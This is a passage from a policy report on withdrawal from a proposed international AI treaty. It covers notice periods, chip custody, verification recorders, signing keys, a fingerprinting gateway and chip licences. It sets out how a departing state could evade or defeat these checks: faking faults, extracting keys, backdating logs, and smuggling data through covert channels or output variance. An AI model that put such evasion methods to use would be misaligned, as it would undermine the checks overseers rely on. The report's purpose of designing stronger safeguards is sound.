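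The draft may also let a departing member block the removal of its own chips, because the council must approve the custodian and Article XV does not suspend the member's seat. The council acts by consensus when it orders a challenge inspection or amends the agreement. If it also had to approve custodians by consensus, the United States or China could give notice and then veto every destination proposed for its chips. In an earlier version, *Article XV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a central international agency oversaw the removal and approved the custodian.

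A state that has left is outside the agreement, and the other members would have little duty to respond. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, Article I requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on states outside the agreement.

The drafting team considers these terms provisional. In an online discussion of the draft, one member expected states to negotiate hard over withdrawal and admitted that, lacking expertise in the subject, they had little confidence in the specific terms. The same person doubted that many states would want to leave, since members would have access to chips for existing AI models while outsiders would be denied chips or risk having their projects disrupted. That argument is strongest for a small state that imports its chips and much weaker for the United States, or for China if it makes its own.

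### Finke's case for four months

Finke starts from a different danger. In his scenario, the NATO states and China have signed, and a state outside the agreement that used to be far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is just starting to build the facilities to house them. The members need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead, so the notice period should be no longer than construction takes.

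Finke takes his construction times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) is due to take 12. He uses the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice.

The argument depends on the members seeing the construction begin. If a rival needs *B* months to build and the members detect the construction after *d* months, they can leave before the rival finishes only if the notice period is at most *B* − *d*. If the build takes four months and detection takes one, a four-month notice period is a month too long. With the same delay and a 12-month build, the notice period could be up to 11 months. Finke acknowledges that his figure would change if construction sped up, or if large-scale monitoring let the members predict or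 prevent an outsider's expansion. He would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

To see how unusual four months' notice would be, he uses *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), a study of exit clauses in international agreements. Four months is at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements, so most require longer notice. The table adds individual treaties, mainly from surveys by Finke and Scher and colleagues. Finke lists six months for the NPT, but the treaty's Article X sets three.

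| Agreement | Notice period | Other terms of exit |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement of what they were |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | As for the NPT |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| START (expired) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No reason needed |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
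| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state at war stays bound until the war ends |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | One state's notice ends the treaty for all |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events; removal or disabling of hardware |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |

The percentile shows that negotiators would find four months familiar. It is not evidence that four months is the right length, because the other treaties' notice periods were not based on how fast anyone can build a data centre.

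The two proposals also differ on the hardware. Finke makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that members cannot switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He does not propose making a leaving state hand over any hardware, so after four months it would have all its chips and no limit on their use. Scher and colleagues would deny chips to an outsider that was catching up and, in the last resort, disrupt its projects. A 12-month notice period is reasonable if the members can do that, but otherwise a law-abiding member could be barred for eight months from training models that a rival was already training.

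### Who gains from a long notice period

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises political scientists' general argument for long notice. On this argument, an exit clause works as insurance for a state nervous about joining, and a long wait before the exit takes effect makes it harder for other states to leave suddenly for their own advantage. For an AI agreement, the wait would extend the response window, provided the host respects the notice period.

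Suppose, for illustration, that a breakout takes six months of preparation, such as collecting data, writing software and hiring staff, followed by a three-month training run. If a state starts preparing on the day it gives notice, it reaches the forbidden capability three months after the preparation or the notice period ends, whichever is later.

| Length of notice | State that starts preparing when it gives notice | State that prepared beforehand |
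|---|---|---|
| None, or ignored | 9 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 15 months |

Four months' notice delays only a state that prepared in advance, which is probably the more dangerous kind. An unprepared state would spend those months preparing anyway. Twelve months' notice delays both and leaves other states more than a year to respond. Inspectors would still be on site during either notice period, which has some value of its own.

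A host under notice could legally do much of its preparation, such as building power stations, buying spare parts, recruiting engineers and planning the training run in detail, because none of this requires forbidden computation. The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts AI research, which would rule out some of this preparation, but research is much harder to monitor than a data center. Notice of withdrawal sets a date when the limits end, as does an agreement with a fixed term. Finke points out that developers who expect such an agreement not to be renewed can spend its last months getting ready. He suggests that the limits might have to be extended to cover such preparation, which would make them harder to enforce.

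Removing hardware during the notice period would counter much of this, because a well-prepared state without chips cannot train anything large. If the 100,000 chips are in servers of eight, workers would have to remove 12,500 servers, or about 34 a day over 12 months and 104 a day over four. Neither rate looks impossible, although dismantling chip factories would take longer, and so might finding a custodian that everyone accepts. Article XV sets no dates within the year, so a host could promise to start in the eleventh month. Monthly quotas would be better for the other members, because a host that missed the first one would reveal its intentions with 11 months of notice left.

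### What ownership is worth

Lawyers have other ways of attaching claims to equipment in a foreign country, and all of them have met a host that had possession.

The simplest arrangement is for a foreign company or government to keep ownership and lease the equipment to the host. Aircraft leasing is a useful comparison because airliners, like AI chips, are expensive and need outside parts and support. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions forced Western leasing companies to cancel their leases on some 400 aircraft in Russia. Russia had joined a treaty designed to help owners repossess aircraft, but it let its airlines re-register the planes at home and continue flying them. The owners recovered few of the planes but a good deal of money, partly through settlements with Russian insurers and partly by suing their own insurers.

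If the owner of the AI chips retained ownership, the result would probably be similar, with some compensation and few chips returned. Ownership is more useful outside the host's borders. If the host tried to sell leased chips or move them abroad, the owner could ask a foreign court to seize them.

Another option is to make an international body the owner. A 1946 convention makes United Nations property immune from search, requisition and confiscation wherever it is, and the IAEA has similar protection. If a treaty body with similar immunity owned the recorders and the mutually verified data centre, host officials who opened them would violate that immunity as well as the AI agreement. The drafters could extend the immunity beyond withdrawal, just as diplomatic law requires a government that breaks off relations to keep respecting the other side's embassy and archives.

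Iran showed the limits of that protection after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran in 1980 to give up the premises, property and documents, but Iran kept the compound for decades and turned part of it into a museum. The captive staff came home in 1981 under a deal in which the United States unfroze Iranian assets.

North Korea did much the same to an international organisation, the consortium that supplied its fuel oil under the 1994 deal and was building two power reactors there. When the consortium suspended the project in 2003, North Korea refused to let it remove its equipment and technical documents until the consortium paid compensation. The last workers left in January 2006 without their vehicles and machinery. For a verification device, the documents may matter more than the machinery, because an archive of recordings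 is no longer secret once the host has copied it, even if it is legally inviolable.

### Return clauses and duties that outlast the treaty

Nuclear suppliers have tried to solve this problem by contract. Under American law, an agreement to supply a country with nuclear material or equipment must normally give the United States the right to demand it back if the recipient tests a nuclear explosive or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The right also covers plutonium that the recipient makes with the supplied items. Congress made this right a general requirement in 1978, four years after India tested a device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

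A return clause gives the supplier a clear claim to the hardware when the recipient leaves, which Canada lacked, and warns the recipient in advance. It gives the supplier no way to collect a reactor, or 12,500 servers, from a government that refuses. Its practical force comes from the supplier's ability to withhold future deliveries. This gives a host that needs new chips every few years a reason to return the old ones, unless it expects to win a decisive lead within months.

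The clause also works only if the hardware came from a foreign supplier. It would suit chips that one member gives another as a reward for joining, but nobody abroad could demand the return of chips that a Chinese company had made in China. The American requirement exempts agreements with recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China.

Drafters can instead let the host keep the hardware and make the monitoring duties last as long as the hardware does. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement with NPT members lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT, but the agency's agreements covering particular plants or materials can continue independently of the treaty. American supply agreements likewise require safeguards on the supplied items for as long as the recipient has them, even if the agreement ends.

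In investment law, the Energy Charter Treaty similarly continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023). This duty has some force because an investor can take the former member to arbitration and pursue that state's assets abroad, without needing access to anything on its territory.

Monitoring requires access to the site, which a host can refuse even when an agreement covers the equipment there. North Korea has had a separate safeguards agreement since 1977 for a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, but no inspector has visited the site since 2009. Still, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention would allow an AI agreement to require that recorders stay connected to any chip ever covered by the agreement, even after the host withdrew. A host that unplugged them after leaving would then be breaching a duty still in force, and could not claim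 that its withdrawal made this lawful. Other governments would have firmer legal grounds for sanctions, and chip suppliers in third countries would find it harder to argue that the breach did not concern them.

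## What could the host learn or misuse from the verification devices it keeps?

A departing host keeps both the AI chips and the verification devices, which foreign engineers helped design and its own engineers can examine for as long as they like. The other parties can no longer monitor the chips, and they also have to worry about the stored records, the keys that sign the devices' reports, and the copies of a design that other countries may still be using. Designers can limit much of this damage in advance.

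### When the reports stop

The host can always stop a recorder from reporting by disconnecting it, but the recorder can be designed so that the other side knows when the record ended. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", in which the other side's computers send the device a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. Only a device with the original secret key can answer correctly, and the other side knows almost at once if the answers stop.

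When recorders stop working, the inspecting side does not know why. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day, based on failure rates Meta published for one of its training clusters. A host preparing to leave could therefore disconnect a few recorders at a time and report the disconnections as faults. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, such excuses weaken deterrence, but an inspecting side that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The essay recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical.

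Separate sensors would also help show why a recorder has stopped reporting. If a power meter on the same rack shows the chips working at full load, the chips have not failed, and an inspector should examine the recorder that day. An open exit leaves no doubt about the cause, because thousands of devices stop reporting together and the government announces the reason.

### Stored records and the secrets in them

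Most records in the host's data centres describe the host's own computing, so it learns nothing new from them. If foreign companies rented chips there, the logs may also contain foreign secrets, such as parts of those companies' models or their customers' data. The inspecting side may also have brought secrets of its own. Harack and colleagues expect some of the tests that inspectors run on AI models to be costly and sensitive. A host that obtained the tests would know what the inspectors look for and could prepare later models to pass.

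The largest collection of such secrets would be in a mutually verified data centre, which would hold material from both sides. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data. If the centre is on the host's territory, that right helps the other side only if it can act before the host's police take control of the building.

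The simplest protection is to store little data. Baker and colleagues list several ways to do this: delete data after a short period, perhaps days, if checks find nothing wrong; keep only a random sample; or leave the data with the organisation that owns it. A recorder can also encrypt what it stores with a public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. If the private key is abroad, a host that opens the recorder finds encrypted files and the public key, which cannot decrypt them.

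The other parties, in turn, worry that the host will destroy or rewrite the evidence. They can guard against rewriting by having each device send a *hash* of every record abroad as soon as it makes the record. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a record of any length. Changing a single character of the record produces a different hash, and nobody can calculate the record from the hash. Harack and colleagues propose network equipment that would keep the full text for the host and stream only the hashes to the other side.

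After an exit, the fingerprints are safe abroad. If the host later rejoins the agreement and opens its archive, inspectors can use them to check whether each record is the original. Inspectors cannot restore a deleted record, so the content survives only if the host preserves it, as with the recordings that Iran kept under seal.

A complete copy of the evidence kept abroad would survive if the host deleted its own, but few governments would let one leave the country in readable form. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that encrypts data twice, once with each side's key, so that neither side can read it alone. A departing host would refuse to supply its key, so the copy would be useful only if the host returned to the agreement. Some designs don't let even an encrypted copy leave. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on equipment that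 engineers could add to existing data centres, confidential data always stays in the monitored facility. This protects the host's secrets better, including from future advances in code-breaking, but if the host leaves the agreement, it has the only copy of the evidence.

Short storage periods have a similar drawback. If the host keeps records for only a few days, it has few foreign secrets to read after leaving the agreement, but returning inspectors also have few records to compare with the fingerprints.

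### The keys that sign reports

Someone who extracted a recorder's signing key could sign false logs. After an open exit, false logs would achieve little at home, because nobody would believe a host that had just expelled the inspectors.

Forgery is more dangerous while the host is still a member, or if it leaves and later wants to return. A member that extracted a key could send inspectors false reports and run any computation it liked. If it left and wanted to rejoin, it could backdate reports to make it look as if it had respected the limits while outside the agreement. If recorders in several countries used the same key, the host could also help another government forge reports from a data centre the host had never entered.

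Backdated reports would fail if the devices normally send time-stamped fingerprints abroad, because no fingerprints would exist for the period the reports cover. Giving every device its own key removes the danger of a shared one. On the day the host leaves, the remaining parties can then publish a revocation list of the keys of all devices on its territory and program their systems to reject anything signed with them. Baker and colleagues point out that revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems, so a stolen key need not create a permanent weakness.

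Giving a device a new identity is harder. *T-Edge* (2024), a study of secure computing on small devices, considers the case where an attacker obtains a device's root secret, from which its other keys derive. If the manufacturer burned that secret into the chip's fuses and left no spare ones, revoking it is infeasible. If the secret is in battery-backed memory, the service that issues keys can erase it and write a new one, possibly remotely. The remaining members would not want to restore the departed host's devices, but they might have to re-key their own devices of the same model if the host had found a way into it. If those devices stored the secret in fuses and had no spares, the members would have to replace the hardware.

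A device can also be designed to erase its key before anyone can read it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a flexHEG in a sealed enclosure with sensors that detect tampering and then wipe its secrets, including the signing key. This mechanism is separate from the device's processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The other parties therefore could not order a wipe when the host announced its exit, and would have to rely on the sensors to react when the host's engineers opened the enclosure.

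*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a design that needs no battery. The device would calculate its key from physical measurements of its enclosure each time it started. Damage to the enclosure would change the measurements, so the device could no longer produce the right key.

Harack and colleagues consider tamper resistance very difficult to achieve against a state that is willing to spend time and money. A departing host has plenty of both, no longer faces inspectors, and may own thousands of identical devices, most of which it can ruin while trying to break in. Drafters should therefore assume that the host will extract some keys, and rely on revocation to limit the harm.

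The device should also contain as few powerful keys as possible. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a flexHEG's processor needs public-key cryptography to sign certificates and to check that software updates are authentic. Checking an update requires only the public key, so a host that extracted everything from the device could imitate it but could not issue updates that devices elsewhere would accept. This protection fails if the host's own company designed the devices and holds the private key for updates, as designers usually do. The remaining members would then have to revoke the company's authority along with the devices' keys.

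### A design that other countries still use

Commercial security hardware has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for storing root secrets. A government laboratory with many devices to study could probably find more. It could keep them secret, use them against the remaining members' devices, or trade them to a member that wanted to cheat. The other members would not know whether it had found anything, and might lose confidence even in devices that were secure.

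Publishing the devices' design beforehand leaves the host much less to learn from keeping them after it exits. Baker and colleagues recommend devices that are as simple as possible, open-source, vetted by both sides and perhaps jointly developed. Harack and colleagues also suggest public testing, with cash rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. A design that is safe only while secret would be a poor choice for equipment in a rival's buildings, even if the host never left the agreement.

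The host would still have devices it could destroy while looking for weaknesses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack, so that people other than the host could find and repair the same weaknesses. It cautions that physical protection is a less established science than cryptography. Experts can examine published software and circuit designs, and sometimes prove them correct, but they have no comparable way to check a physical enclosure.

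States that cannot agree on one trusted supplier could build some parts twice. In one arrangement Aarne and Petrie describe, two blocs each design and manufacture a security processor to the same specification. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would not help its maker unless the other had it too. One bloc's enclosure could also be nested inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to be affordable, even if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of an AI chip. For network recorders, Harack and colleagues suggest adding a third device from a credible third party, with an automatic alert if the fingerprints disagree.

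Duplication protects the remaining members less if one of the two suppliers leaves. Suppose the United States and China each supply one processor for every recorder, and one of them withdraws. It already knows its own processor completely and has units of the other on its territory. Recorders in third countries would still need both processors to agree, but the departed supplier might be able to subvert its own processor and would be studying the other. It could also stop delivering spares. With a third processor in each recorder, the departed supplier would have one more to defeat. Giving the remaining members the right to manufacture the missing part would solve the supply problem.

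Joint manufacturing also needs checks on the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand in depth. If a supplier had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would fall to about 10%. Sampling would therefore be more likely to expose a plan to falsify reports from a whole data centre than to find the single compromised device that might be enough to steal a model.

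### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to avoid having to trust a rival's chip. Their Secure Gateway Device would stand between a data centre's computers and the outside world and fingerprint everything that entered or left. The operator would have to route all outside connections through it. Data leaving the cluster would go through the following steps.

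1. A packet of data reaches the gateway before the operator encrypts it for the internet, so the gateway handles readable content.
2. A component known as an active warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely, such as certain port numbers, because a host could hide messages in them. The two sides generate the random replacement values together. Each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can steer the result.
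3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. A processor that the inspecting side trusts calculates a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends it down a dedicated optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter, which divides the light in the fibre, gives the host a copy of everything sent. The host can thus confirm that the hashes are correct and that nothing else leaves. A device belonging to the host also controls the timing of the hashes, and the inspecting side checks that device through a splitter of its own.

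Each side can watch what the other's processors send, so neither has to trust them. The host stores the readable data, and the inspecting side stores hashes of it. Later, the inspecting side picks hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a trusted facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

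The gateway is still a concept, and its designers write that it needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that dedicated hardware would close the gap, since other engineers have already built active wardens that work at 100 gigabits per second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

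Storage looks affordable. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, the host would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Repeating a computation does not always give the same output, so the checking facility has to tolerate small differences, and a host could encode a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think that making AI computations exactly repeatable could close most of this leak. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, but the host's staff would have many opportunities to create another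 way out.

### What a host would have after seizing the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues do not discuss withdrawal, so the table and the paragraphs after it are this report's analysis of their design.

| Part of the gateway | What the host obtains | Its use after an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Readable data behind the hashes | Nothing new, since the host stored it all along | The host can delete it and so prevent any later check |
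| Hash processor trusted by the inspecting side | A device that performs a published calculation; the paper describes no secret key in it | Little, unless its builders add a signing key |
| Inspecting side's random-number device | Random numbers not yet used | None once traffic bypasses the gateway |
| Warden, splitters and fibres | Network equipment of a known design | Spare parts |
| Hashes already sent | Its own copy of them | None; it cannot alter the copy abroad |

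The host would gain very little, which is the design's main attraction for an agreement that may end badly. If the hashes had to cross the host's territory on their way abroad, the builders would probably add a signing key to protect them, and the precautions for keys would then apply.

After the host left, the other parties would be unable to use their archive of hashes, because every challenge depends on the host to supply the data. Records they had not yet challenged would stay unchecked. If they issued challenges monthly, a host with 100,000 H100s that left just before the next round could have done about 10^26 FLOP of unchecked work. With weekly challenges, it could have done about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Frequent checks are therefore worth more in an agreement that a host may leave suddenly than in a permanent one.

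An open exit would also defeat the gateway's main purpose, which is to keep the results of forbidden jobs from leaving the cluster. The gateway does not stop the host from running such jobs, so a host could train a model secretly, leave it on the cluster's disks, announce its withdrawal and carry the disks out of the building. To prevent this, inspectors would need to check the computing inside the cluster as it happens, for instance with recorders between the chips. Cankaya and colleagues leave such checks to separate work.

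The archive abroad is also a risk to the host. Nobody can reverse a hash, but anyone can guess a short text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. In the simplest version of the gateway, one hash might cover a single token (a word or part of a word), and a language model has about 200,000 of these. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful passages of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing packets in groups of, for example, 100. After an exit, the other side would have years to guess and little reason for restraint, so a cautious host should insist on the larger groups before any hashes leave the country.

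### Beside the chip or inside it

Engineers can inspect an external recorder more thoroughly than an AI chip, because the recorder can use older, simpler chips that both sides can check. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. If someone finds a flaw in the recorder, the parties can replace it and leave the AI chip in service. They could still have to replace millions of recorders if every chip needs one, but replacing the chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million H100s at $120 billion.

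The host can easily remove an external device, but an on-chip function is much harder to separate from the chip. Some chips can issue signed statements about their software, which depend on a cryptographic identity unique to each chip, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor.) After an exit, such a chip could still issue truthful statements, but the host would decide whether anyone saw them. If the host sold the chip abroad, a buyer in a member state could use the function to check the chip's identity and perhaps some of its history. Some on-chip designs could also stop a chip from working without a valid licence.

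The host would put more at risk by breaking on-chip verification functions than by breaking a purpose-built recorder, where a flaw would affect only the agreement. The same on-chip circuits may protect commercial data in millions of chips around the world, including those of the remaining members, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production.

On-chip verification is also further from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies on-chip FLOP metering, one of the functions a treaty would need most, as still requiring research and development. Harack and colleagues write that new chips with such functions would take at least a few years to replace existing ones.

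A host that makes its own AI chips already knows their security circuits, so it would learn nothing from taking the chips apart. Its engineers would study the external devices instead.

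## How much computing power would the host keep, and could it be switched off?

The host in the opening example keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents, which deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% of their peak speed. At that rate, they reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in about seven hours, and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

| Total computation | What the figure marks | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
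|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | The draft agreement requires approval and monitoring above this | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | The draft agreement forbids larger training runs | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Approximate training computation of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU law presumes that general-purpose models trained with more pose systemic risk | 29 days | 2.9 days |
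| 10^26 FLOP | A hundred times the draft agreement's limit | 289 days | 29 days |

The host might also forgo a large training run and use the chips to run AI models that do AI research. Many researchers fear an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow such a loop about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. By that estimate, disabling half the host's chips would slow the loop by a factor of only 1.7.

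### What would slow the host down

A lack of electricity would not stop the host from running the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the host's 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 100 megawatts, which its data centres already used while the agreement was in force.

A lack of spare parts would matter little in the first month. The failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues took from a Meta cluster implies about 48 unexpected failures a day among 100,000 chips, or 1,400 in 29 days. If every failure permanently removed a server of eight chips, the host would lose 11% of its chips in that time. A restart or a new cable fixes many faults, so the real loss would be smaller, but without replacements it would add up over several years.

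The chips would keep running on the software they had on the day of the exit. The host would lose later bug fixes and the help of the manufacturer's engineers, and might struggle to get a large run working efficiently. If it used 20% of the chips' capacity instead of 40%, it would need 14 hours to pass 10^24 FLOP and 58 days to reach 10^26. Losing foreign staff could have a similar effect in a country that relied on them. This loss would matter less in the United States or China, which have large AI companies of their own.

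A lack of new chips would hurt the host most in the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies the supply depends on. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Even the United States would depend on some of these suppliers after leaving the agreement.

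According to an analysis cited in *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG study (2025), a generation of chips remains useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears. A host without new chips would therefore probably fall behind the leading developers within a few years. It could still break the draft agreement's limit in the first seven hours, because that limit stays fixed as the state of the art advances.

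### How an expiring licence works

None of these shortages would stop a training run that takes hours or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to a monitored facility as a last resort. This is reliable while inspectors or a cooperative operator control the building, but after an exit the host controls it alone. The remaining parties would then need a shutdown mechanism built into the chips.

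Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four include kill switches, and three include licences checked by the chip's firmware, the basic software that runs a device. One proposal includes both, and two include neither.

A switch that needs a "stop" command is a poor fit for an open exit, because the command has to reach a chip in the host's building. With an *operating licence*, the chip instead stops unless it receives a fresh signed permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* outlines the most detailed circuit design for this, by the engineer James Petrie.

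1. A circuit on the chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the licensing parties.
2. If those parties are satisfied that the operator has kept the rules, they sign a licence that includes the number.
3. The chip checks the signature against public keys that the manufacturer wrote permanently into it. It also checks the random number, so that an old licence does not work twice.
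4. If both are right, the chip adds to an internal allowance, which falls as the chip computes.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without.

Petrie would scatter thousands of these circuits across each chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100. To switch the chips off, the licensing parties only have to stop signing licenses, which they can do without access to the host's building.

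### How a flexHEG receives its rules

A flexHEG, the secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, could turn the chip on and off and also hold a set of rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. *Part III* of the flexHEG study (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how governments could change those rules after the chips were in use.

1. A small group of states or blocs, called approvers, agrees on an update to the rules. Every approver signs it.
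2. The device checks the signatures against the approvers' public keys, which the manufacturer loaded when it assembled the device. It refuses an update that lacks a signature, and it also refuses to return to an earlier version.
3. Each update has a lifetime, for example three months, which a clock in the device counts down. Early versions might last only a month so that the approvers could correct mistakes quickly.
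4. Before the lifetime ends, the approvers either sign a new update or extend the current one. An extension needs fewer signatures than new rules do, perhaps those of a majority.
5. If neither arrives in time, the device locks the chip or falls back to a more restrictive set of basic rules.

Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it. Extensions are easier to approve because otherwise a single approver could lock down every chip in the world by refusing to sign anything.

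After an approver leaves, the number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can switch the hardware off. The table covers a departing state that keeps its signing key and vote.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Can the departing state keep its own chips on? | Can it shut off the others' chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approver | Yes | No |
| Both of two approvers | No | Yes |
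| Two of three approvers | Only with an ally | Only with an ally |
| Each side's chips need the rival's signature | No | Yes, the rival's |

No rule based on counting signatures works well if the United States and China are the only approvers. If one signature is enough, the departing state can license its own devices, and if both are required, it can shut down the other side's by refusing to sign. A third approver helps as long as it does not side with the departing state. The treaty could also cancel a state's vote when it leaves, but the approvers would have to load that rule onto the devices before anyone announced a withdrawal, because the departing state could veto it afterwards.

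An extension would also have to specify which chips it covers. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, it prolongs a set of rules rather than the licence of a particular device, so a general extension for the remaining members would also keep the host's chips running. To exclude the host, the parties would need something like the single-device licences that Aarne and Petrie discuss separately.

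Majority extensions also carry a risk while everyone is still a member. All approvers could sign stricter rules, and a few of them could then secretly extend the old ones for use in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, having chips report which version they run, or keeping each approver's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details of the last idea to further research.

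Even a perfect lock would restrict only the chips that have one. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing new ones without flexHEGs. The other states would have time to react, since building up a stock of new chips takes much longer than unplugging a recorder.

### What the host can compute before its licences expire

A host that plans its exit will leave just after a renewal. The table is this report's own calculation and assumes that all 100,000 chips have fresh licences on the day of the exit, that the host immediately uses them for one training run, and that every lock works when the licences expire.

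| Licence period | Computation before expiry | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 311 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 104 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 24 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 |
| 7 hours | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 |

The three-month licence lifetime that Aarne and Petrie give as an example would thus do almost nothing to enforce a limit as low as 10^24, though it is sensible for distributing new rules, which is their purpose for it. To keep a departing host under the limit, the parties would have to renew its licences about every seven hours, or every 42 minutes if the host had a million chips.

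Issuing the licences would be easy, since renewing 100,000 chips every seven hours takes about four signatures a second. The difficulty is reliability, because an outage of more than seven hours, caused by a cut cable or a failed server, would stop every chip in the country, including those used by hospitals and banks.

Staggered expiry dates would help a little. If the dates were spread evenly over 90 days, the host could no longer choose a moment when all its licences had just been renewed. Its chips would have 45 days left on average, which would halve the total to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

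Shortening licences during a notice period would help more. The agreement could cut them from 90 days to seven hours once a state announces that it is leaving. This rule would have to be explicit, because a state that has given notice is still a member and could otherwise claim its usual licences. A government that intended to break out would give no notice, and could then use the hardware until its current licences expired. The damage from a sudden exit therefore depends on the ordinary licence period.

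Expiry also does nothing about a model that the host has already finished, which it could run on any chips that still worked.

### A restricted fallback mode

A chip could slow down instead of shutting off when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from a RAND report on chip security in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The idea resembles an Intel product that unlocks features of a processor after the customer pays for them.

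At 1% of capacity, the host's 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. They would need 29 days to pass 10^24 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^26. The scheme would therefore delay a run just over the draft agreement's 10^24 limit by about a month, but it would seriously obstruct a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would also cut all civilian use of the chips to 1%.

Aarne and Petrie describe a possible fallback in which a flexHEG might allow any computation if it could confirm that its chip belonged to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. If the limit were 16 chips, as for unmonitored sites in the draft agreement, the host could split its stock into 6,250 clusters running at full speed. Each cluster would need about five years to pass 10^24 FLOP. Hospitals and companies could keep using existing models that fit on 16 chips.

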